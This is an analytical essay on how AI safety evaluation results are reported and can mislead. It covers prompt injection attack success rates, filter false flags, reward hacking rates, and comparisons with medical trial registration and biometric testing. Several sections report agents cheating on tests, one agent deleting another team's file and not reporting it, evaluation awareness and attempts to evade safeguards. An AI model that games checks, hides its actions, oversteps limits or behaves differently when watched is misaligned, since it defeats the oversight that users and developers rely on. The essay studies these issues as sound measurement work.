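The UK's AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested OpenAI's latest models on a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. They estimate what somebody could do after defeating the safeguards. A test with the safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user could do, so quoting its result as a measure of the model's abilities would make the model look safer than it is.

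### One attempt or a hundred

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attackers, that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If each attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, by the same calculation as pass@k. A developer can therefore describe the same defence as stopping 99% of attempts or as failing against 63% of attackers who try 100 times.

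Attempts are often not independent. Some targets are much better protected than others, and an attack that failed once will probably fail again on the same target, so the chance of success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can make it rise faster, unless the provider notices and closes the account.

The best published figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read for its user, such as an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports rates for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's own card, and the other two rows come from the September card. The tests differ, so the rows are better evidence of the effect of repeated attempts than of which model is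 safest.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested | Same number, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | – | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula's prediction of 38% at ten attempts is nearly right, but its prediction at 100 attempts is far too high. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others almost impossible. If every attack failed in a third of the scenarios, the success rate could not exceed 67%, however many attempts the attacker made.

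Fable 5.1's low attack success rates are based on very few successes. Anthropic counts five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. In 23% of the runs, a filter redirected the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the result partly reflects that model's behavior. Users would experience the same redirection, and the rate was about the same with and without it.

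The average also hides large differences between uses. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it was controlling a screen, but in 0.3% when it was writing code. Safeguards also change the score. VentureBeat reports that single attempts to attack Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

Changing the attacks in a test can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in the summer that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. By September the figure was 4.8%, probably mostly because the test had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Gray Swan picks attacks that have worked on several models, so a typical amateur would do worse. But Anthropic leaves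 out models that Gray Swan's contestants had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. The published rates may be too low for an attacker who can practise on the model itself.

### Counting attackers or counting models

Contest results can be reported per message or per participant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes figures from contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In these contests, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, while 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

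The participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average. Almost three quarters of them never succeeded, and the rest averaged 133 successes each. If everyone had sent 1,260 messages, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Some people were presumably much better at it or tried much longer. A company worried about skilled attackers would learn little from either average and would need the success rate of the best few participants.

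Counting the share of models that failed at least once gives the most alarming result. Gray Swan (2025) reports that in an earlier contest it ran with the AI Security Institute, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded (3.4%). The Decoder reported that 100% of the agents had failed at least one test. But each of the 22 models faced about 82,000 attempts on average. Even a model that failed only once per 20,000 attempts would have had a 98% chance of failing at least once, so the 100% figure does not distinguish weak models from strong ones.

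### Forty thousand false flags

Safeguards can also fail by stopping people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A misuse filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Each day it raises 95 correct flags and about 40,000 false ones. Only about one flag in 422 is correct, because harmful requests are rare.

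The company could truthfully say that its filter catches 95% of misuse and leaves 99.6% of legitimate requests alone. If staff spent two minutes reviewing each flag, the company would need about 170 reviewers working eight hours a day. A user who made 50 harmless requests a day would trigger the filter about once every five days.

A second check can greatly improve precision. Anthropic screens all traffic for cyber misuse with a quick test of the model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. Suppose a second stage in the example kept 95% of the correct flags and cleared 99% of the false ones. About 90 correct flags and 400 false ones would remain, so precision would rise from 0.2% to 18%, but the system would miss five more requests.

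The acceptable number of false flags depends on what happens after a request is flagged. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so a user flagged by mistake gets a somewhat weaker answer. If a flag led to a closed account or a police report, 40,000 false flags a day would be unacceptable.

### Refusals of what?

Laboratories publish several rates that look like the 95% and 0.4% in this example but have different denominators. These rates are from the September card.

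| Published figure | Result | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% without a system prompt, 99.53% on Claude's consumer site | Harmful test prompts |
| Over-refusals | 0% without a system prompt, 0.34% on the consumer site | Harmless test prompts on sensitive subjects |
| Help with permitted security work | 98.4% | Runs of 61 harmless or dual-use prompts |
| Requests handed to an older model | 23% | Runs of a prompt-injection test |

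The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. With it, the share of harmful test prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while over-refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. For the chatbot above, that would mean about five fewer harmful answers a day and, if one request in 100 touched a sensitive subject, about 340 unnecessary refusals. A developer that published only one of the two rates could make either setting look better.

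Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's 0% over-refusal rate without the filters that surround the model in production, which it says will continue to block some harmless uses. The 23% rate includes filters, but it comes from a test full of attacks and coding tasks, so it is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary conversation.

In a test closer to real use, Anthropic also sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's. Because the denominator is legitimate cybersecurity work, the result is useful to a security engineer but of little use for estimating how often the filters block unrelated requests, such as those for recipes.

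None of these rates is a precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. To report one, a laboratory would have to check a sample of real flags. The human or automated judges would make mistakes too, but even a rough estimate would show whether most flagged users were misusing the model.

A model that becomes more willing to help everyone can wrongly refuse fewer permitted requests while wrongly assisting with more malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested, it assisted with permitted security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious ones at the lowest. An announcement that mentioned only the first result would have made the model seem better at telling the two apart.

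### What zero failures prove

A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent trials, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. So passing all 300 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of this upper limit.

Anthropic's election test has 300 harmful prompts. Claude Mythos 5 handled all of them safely, and Mythos 5.1 failed one when tested without a system prompt. The upper confidence limits on their failure rates are about 1% and 1.6%, so the single failure is hardly evidence that the newer model is worse.

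Whether 1% is a lot depends on what it is a percentage of. If a model failed in 1% of all uses, five million uses a day would produce 50,000 failures. The election figure applies only to harmful election requests. If one use in 10,000 were such a request, there would be 500 a day, and up to five would get a harmful answer.

A perfect score on a small test can easily produce an overconfident headline. Attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, and The Decoder suggested that the problem might be solved. But that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk, and the test was too small to rule out that rate.

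The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the model will get in use, but attackers look for the cases that testers missed. In the September card's browser test, the attacks were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Zero successes with those attacks would be weaker evidence that the newer model resists attack than zero successes by someone who had spent a month attacking it.

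A count of zero failures also depends on how a failure is defined. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 and obtained no working exploit from it alone, but in four sessions it obtained one with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 had supplied only material its policy allows and that the second model supplied the critical steps. That seems a fair defence of the filter, but a company that might be attacked cares whether the two models together can produce an exploit, and counting those sessions gives four failures.

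### Cheating in 0.8% or 62.8% of runs

Safety tests increasingly measure what models do when nobody is attacking them. In early December 2026, Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking on its tracker. Reward hacking means passing a task's automated check without doing the task properly, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

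A nearly eightyfold difference is much too large to be noise, so the tracker is good evidence that Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in situations like these. But the tracker doesn't measure how often either model cheats in ordinary use. Suppose one real task in 200 offers a similar temptation, and the models never cheat otherwise. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then cheat on about one task in 320, and Astra on one in 25,000. If such temptations arose in one task in five, both rates would be forty times higher.

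Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4% of the average, however common it is in practice. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. A user could avoid the one scenario where the first model cheats, but the second model might cheat in any of them.

Other sets of tasks give quite different rates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the AI Security Institute examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks. According to 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. These models are older than the leaders on Gray Swan's list, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

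A single set of runs can yield several cheating rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up about 15% of all runs and 37% of all passes. The 37% figure is the right one for judging how far to trust a pass, and the 15% figure for judging how often a model passes by cheating. Kouremetis also reports a 33% propensity to cheat, which presumably includes attempts that didn't lead to a pass.

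Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by the US standards institute NIST, cited by Kouremetis, found it in 0.3% of logs from a similar set of exercises. Different models and tasks may explain part of the gap, but so may the search method. NIST cautions that its current tool may have missed cases. As with ShotSpotter's complaints, undetected errors are left out of the numerator.

### Hard scenarios or real traffic?

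Testers have good reasons to choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If a model cheats on one ordinary task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks will probably find nothing, while 25 well-chosen scenarios may reveal the problem. In these scenarios, testers also know the correct behaviour, which is often unclear in real work. A rare failure may also be the one that matters most. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) supports this approach by quoting the argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, though a model might be more careful when it recognises that a mistake would be serious.

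Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the audit found evidence linking the model's sense that it was being tested to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because of the test, the audit makes it look safer than it is in use, but the percentage alone doesn't show the direction or size of the effect.

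The setting can matter more than the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than tests of single agents suggest.

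Measuring real traffic avoids guessing how common each situation is. It can also reveal problems that attack tests aren't designed to find. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that most research on leaks has studied deliberate attacks, although agents can also expose sensitive information when a user makes a harmless request.

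Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and found that, for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get round safeguards or restrictions, or similar misbehaviour. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. At 200 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of tasks. The figure also includes only misbehaviour that the monitoring caught, and employees' work may differ from that of the public.

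Outsiders can collect incidents but usually lack the denominator, which is the total number of tasks. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts. It classifies 6.0% of the reports as reward hacking and 3.4% as severe. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went well, so these shares don't show how often agents misbehave. Only the companies that run the models know how many tasks went unreported, so only they can calculate that rate.

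## Have reporting rules worked in other fields?

Medicine and biometrics (the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other features) have for decades had rules meant to stop researchers and companies from picking the figures that suit them. These rules use three tools. Standard definitions make everyone calculate a rate the same way and report the same items. Advance commitment means researchers name their measure of success before they see any results. Outside checking means someone independent compares a report with the original plan or repeats the test. The rules have probably helped, but often only modestly, because people could break many of them with few consequences.

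### Choosing the outcome before the trial

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick whichever came out best. Suppose a trial measures 14 independent outcomes of a drug that does nothing. At the usual standard of statistical significance, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^14, or 30%. Outcomes in real trials are related, which usually lowers this chance, but it can still be far above 2.5%.

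Medicine addresses this kind of hidden selection with trial registration. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers enter their planned outcomes in a public registry that records the date. They name a primary outcome, which they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and list the rest as secondary. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring advance registration for publication in its members' journals.

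In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| Result for the primary outcome | Published before 2000, none registered in advance | Published from 2000 on, all registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
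| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% before 2000 to 8% afterwards. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the earlier share.

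This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. All of the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain it equally well. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a shift to stronger comparison drugs, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo.

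A change in the type of outcome explains little of the fall. The primary outcome was a measure such as blood pressure, weight or artery width in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones, and a drug can shift these measures more easily than the number of deaths. But even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

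Comparing trials from the same period avoids most of these problems and shows a much smaller difference. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) looked at 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012. Of the registered trials, 52% reported a positive result, compared with 61% of the unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and other features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive (confidence interval 2% to 22%).

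Even that difference may not come from advance commitment. Of the 593 registered trials, 373 were registered late, after the study had started or finished, and these were about as likely to be positive as those registered on time. Perhaps careful researchers are more likely to register. On the other hand, Odutayo and colleagues used the outcome that each paper called primary. A trial could still count as positive if researchers had registered one outcome and published another, so the study may understate what registration could do if everyone kept to their plans.

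*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared effect sizes instead. Treatments tended to look better in trials that weren't registered in advance, with odds ratios about 19% more favourable, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All three studies point in the same direction, but they leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

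### Do researchers keep to their plans?

Registration can help only if someone notices when a paper departs from the registered plan. In late 2015, a team at the University of Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes after a trial starts as long as the paper says so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when the team sent the journals a correction letter for each trial with an undisclosed change.

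| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 | 18 of 22 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 | 24 of 34 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 | 27 of 28 |
| All five | 67 | 58 | 23 | 74 of 97 |

Of the 67 trials, 87% needed a correction letter, but that includes trials with any discrepancy, even a single missing secondary outcome. Only 13 trials (19%) failed to report a planned primary outcome at all. The papers also added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

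The two journals that rejected every letter had the best record on primary outcomes. The New England Journal of Medicine reported all but one correctly, and for 19 of its 22 trials it had made available a plan dating from before the trial. A journal's willingness to print criticism is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its papers, although the BMJ and Annals published too few trials for a firm comparison.

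The New England Journal told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also said that readers could compare a paper with its registry entry themselves, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Both it and JAMA blamed missing outcomes on a lack of space, even though papers had room for several unplanned ones. Annals objected that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is reasonable, but CONSORT already allows changes if they are disclosed. Across the 58 trials, the journals issued one formal correction about outcomes.

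Goldacre and colleagues analysed the researchers' replies in a companion paper. One team made a better argument when it said it had settled its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. If so, it couldn't have picked the outcomes that favoured the drug. But readers can't know this if the paper doesn't mention the change.

Departures from registered plans are also common elsewhere. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. More recent articles showed no sign of improvement. Many of the articles didn't record whether discrepancies were disclosed or harmless, so some may have been. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*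 (2026), the primary outcome differed between registry and publication in 8 of 45 trials, and the secondary outcomes differed in 30. This comparison used the last version of each registry entry, so it would have missed any change that researchers had also made in the registry.

Giving reviewers the registered plan doesn't seem to be enough. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised test at 13 medical journals, in which reviewers of some manuscripts received a sheet listing the registered primary outcome. Among accepted papers, the published outcome matched a clear, timely registration in 27 of 68 with the sheet (40%) and 40 of 105 without it (38%). The estimate was too imprecise to rule out an improvement of up to 15 percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

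Assigning someone to make the comparison looks more promising. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), two journals gave 21 manuscripts to reviewers assigned specifically to look for undisclosed changes, and authors addressed most of the points these reviewers raised. The feasibility study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the changes ordinary reviewers would have caught.

### What a checklist can get authors to report

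CONSORT covers trials of treatments. Its counterpart for diagnostic tests is STARD, which dates from 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current list of 30 items. Several of them would expose the reporting choices behind the inflated figures in earlier sections:

- A diagram shows how many people entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage and how many received each test result.
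- A two-by-two table, or its equivalent for tests with more than two results, gives the counts behind the rates.
- Authors give the threshold for a positive result and say whether they chose it in advance or after exploring the data.
- They explain how they handled unclear results, such as a case in which nobody could establish whether the patient had the disease.

ShotSpotter's unconfirmed alerts are unclear results of this kind. Under STARD, the company would have had to say that it counted them as correct.

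The 2003 version had little effect at first. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, studies published after it reported an average of 1.4 more of the 25 items. Many journals had only recommended the list. The journal Radiology made it compulsory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 of the journal's papers from 2015 with 27 from 2019.

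| Share of papers that reported | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| Threshold of the test, and whether set in advance | 59% | 70% |
| How authors handled unclear results | 28% | 22% |
| Two-by-two table or equivalent | 5% | 11% |

The flow diagram became almost universal, probably because an editor can see at a glance whether a paper has one. The two-by-two table is just as easy to spot and would let readers calculate any rate they wanted, but only 3 of the 27 later papers included it. Readers can rebuild the table if a paper gives the hit rate, the false positive rate and the number of patients with and without the disease, so omitting it does less damage in those cases.

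Overall, the papers reported about 2.2 more of the 29 items that Stahl and colleagues scored, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. Some of this gain might have happened without the new rule. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that adherence in heart imaging was flat before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 points a year, which would add 6 points over four years. The jump in flow diagrams is far too large for such a trend to explain, so making the list compulsory almost certainly led more papers to include them.

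### Checklists for medical AI

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends these lists to AI systems that diagnose. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers, for instance, how the system fits into the clinic's workflow. That information would have helped readers of the sepsis studies, in which so much depended on when the alerts arrived. STARD-AI appeared in September 2025, so there has been little time to find out whether authors follow it.

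More evidence exists for TRIPOD+AI, a similar list for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health.

| Studies reviewed | Average share of TRIPOD+AI items reported |
|---|---|
| 22 studies predicting the course of COVID-19 | 28% (mean) |
| 28 studies of sexual health in cancer patients | 60% (mean) |
| 30 studies of drug treatment for oesophageal cancer | 65% (median) |

The first row comes from *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026). Its title refers to a comparison with conventional statistical models, which met 38% of the items in the older TRIPOD list. The two groups were scored against different lists, so the gap doesn't show that machine-learning researchers report less. Many of the COVID-19 studies probably also came out before TRIPOD+AI was published in 2024, so for those studies the 28% measures how much researchers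 reported without the list, not how well they followed it.

Adherence scores also depend on the choice of denominator. In *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026), the source of the third row, the lowest-scoring study met 23 of 56 criteria, or 41%, but the lowest percentage the review reports is 47.9%, or 23 out of 48. The reviewers apparently left out criteria that didn't apply to a study. That is sensible, but other reviewers may count those criteria, so the three averages aren't strictly comparable.

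Only 17% of the oesophageal cancer studies explained how they handled class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. The figure was 25% in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, the review behind the second row. Authors therefore often leave out information that readers need to judge whether high accuracy means anything when true cases are rare.

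### Three correct error rates for one camera

Face recognition has had standard definitions for years. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795 covers how to test biometric systems and report their performance. It has two basic measures. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. When a system searches a list of people, testers instead count wrong alerts per search.

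These definitions didn't settle the London dispute over false alerts, because each side could calculate its preferred rate correctly. Suppose a camera's software has a false match rate of one in a million and compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people. Each passer-by then has about a 1% chance of at least one false match. If 100,000 people walk past and the software recognises 8 of the 10 who are on the watchlist, there will be about 1,000 false alerts and 8 correct ones. The developer can report an error rate of 0.0001% per comparison, the police 1% per passer-by and a critic 99% per alert.

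Standard definitions specify the denominator of each rate, so an outsider can convert one rate into another if the deployer also publishes the counts. They don't determine which of these figures belongs in a press release. The per-comparison rate is useful for comparing software, and a laboratory can measure it without knowing where the police will put the cameras.

### Testing by someone who holds the pictures

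Biometrics also has the best-established system of outside testing. The US standards institute NIST has tested face-recognition algorithms since the 1990s. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs all of it on the same pictures and scores it with the same measures. European authorities rely mainly on these results, according to *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases.

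The brief gives reasons for not relying on developers' own tests. Developers may not reveal which pictures they used, and they usually test only their own product, so a buyer can't compare products. Hiring a private laboratory doesn't fully solve these problems, because it generally tests one system for one client and keeps the data confidential.

NIST's tests are narrower than a buyer might assume. ISO/IEC 19795-1 distinguishes three kinds of evaluation:

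- A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored data in a laboratory.
- A scenario evaluation tests a complete system in a standardised imitation of its intended setting.
- An operational evaluation tests the system where it will work, on the people it will meet there.

Large comparisons like NIST's are technology evaluations. eu-LISA notes that the other two types would be hard for an outside body to run regularly, because each has to fit a particular application. So a police force that cites a good NIST result doesn't know how well its own cameras will work on its streets. The brief makes a strong case that independent tests are more comparable and more transparent, but it doesn't measure whether they have made developers' advertising more accurate.

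### Which tool fixes which problem?

Committing in advance to what will be reported is the most direct remedy for hidden selection, and the heart trials suggest that its effect could be large. But it does not prevent a poor choice of measure. The Metropolitan Police could have promised years ahead to report false alerts per face scanned, kept the promise, and still given most readers the wrong impression.

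A rule that requires the underlying counts is better for that problem because readers can then choose their own denominator. Radiology's experience suggests that such a rule needs an editor, regulator or buyer willing to reject reports that omit the counts. Standard definitions are still useful because they prevent slogans that omit the unit, such as "one severe error per 100,000".

Neither a registered plan nor a perfect two-by-two table corrects for errors that nobody recorded. If police officers don't report ShotSpotter's false alerts, the error count will be too low even if researchers use both. Somebody has to collect new evidence, for instance by firing test shots.

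Outside checkers also need some power over the result. The Oxford team found hundreds of discrepancies but depended on the journals to correct them, whereas a developer can't get a NIST score without taking NIST's test. Checking also takes a lot of work, which was one reason the Oxford team dropped its plan to continue after six weeks. Goldacre and colleagues argue that journals could do the same checks with less effort, because they can ask the authors to explain an apparent discrepancy before publication.

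## What should a report on a frontier AI evaluation have to disclose?

A report on a frontier AI evaluation should give the counts behind every rate, so that readers can calculate the figure they need. It should also disclose how many tasks, runs and model versions the developer tried, including any left out of the headline result. None of the standards and laws discussed here requires all of this, although the most detailed standard covers much of it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. None requires a false-alarm rate.

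### Four proposed standards

The most detailed standard is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for the reports that companies publish alongside new models, with advice from 23 outside experts. The criteria apply to benchmarks that test whether a model knows enough to help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. To get full marks, a developer must, among other things:

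- give the number of questions and, if it used only some of them, the size of the full test and how it chose the subset
- name the versions of the model it tested and the safeguards that were active
- describe its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and sampling methods it used to get the best out of the model
- give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before running the test

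STREAM requires reports to give a denominator and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues show why with a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% over five runs. The same model scores 63.7% with better supporting software, more computation and only the best of five answers counted. On a test of weapons knowledge, the lower score would be the flattering one because it would make the model look safer.

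The standard covers only how well a company reports its tests. A report can meet every criterion even if the tests themselves are "highly flawed", as long as readers can find that out from the report.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter summary for any general-purpose model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score, and any risk assessments from outsiders. The sample cards have no column for the number of runs, the uncertainty or excluded questions, but they do make some other omissions easy to see. For example, the card for OLMo 2, an openly available model, gives a safety score of 80.6 with "N.A" in the metric column, so readers can see that the card doesn't explain what the score measures.

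*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project, despite the similar name. Its software collects published scores and flags missing information, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

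Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Data collection may explain some of the gap, since a setting that a company mentions in a long PDF may never have reached the database. The Evaluation Cards field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

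Even this paper gives two very different figures for the same problem. Its introduction reports that scores from different organisations differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of comparable results (51.9%). Its results section reports such a difference in only 7.2% of the model and benchmark pairs reported by several parties. The second denominator is larger, perhaps because it includes pairs whose scores couldn't be compared because the parties used different metrics.

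The fourth standard, VERSIO-AI, is for academic papers, which often have the opposite problem of making AI look worse than it is.

### What three company reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have followed it. The reviewers had all helped write the standard, but they sent each company their assessment of its report and considered its objections before finishing.

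At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single test, because some are alternatives (a test may have human or automated graders, for example). For 16 of the 23, at least one report partly or fully met the criterion, and no report met the other seven. The count of 16 overstates how well any single report did, because it is based on the best mark for each criterion across all the tests in all three reports. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Two of OpenAI's tests met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22.

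None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a clear statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. Other gaps affected how readers would understand particular scores:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct option. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.
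- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. But on the virology test the experts had taken the harder format, so that comparison makes Gemini look more capable than it was.
- Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and described it only in general terms. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

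Three reports from one spring are weak evidence about current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's 2026 system cards fit that impression, since they give the number of trials and attack success rates at several attempt counts.

### Papers that make AI look worse than it is

Academic papers can understate AI performance if they test an old model and draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to go through 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the most capable model tested with the best one publicly available when the tests took place.

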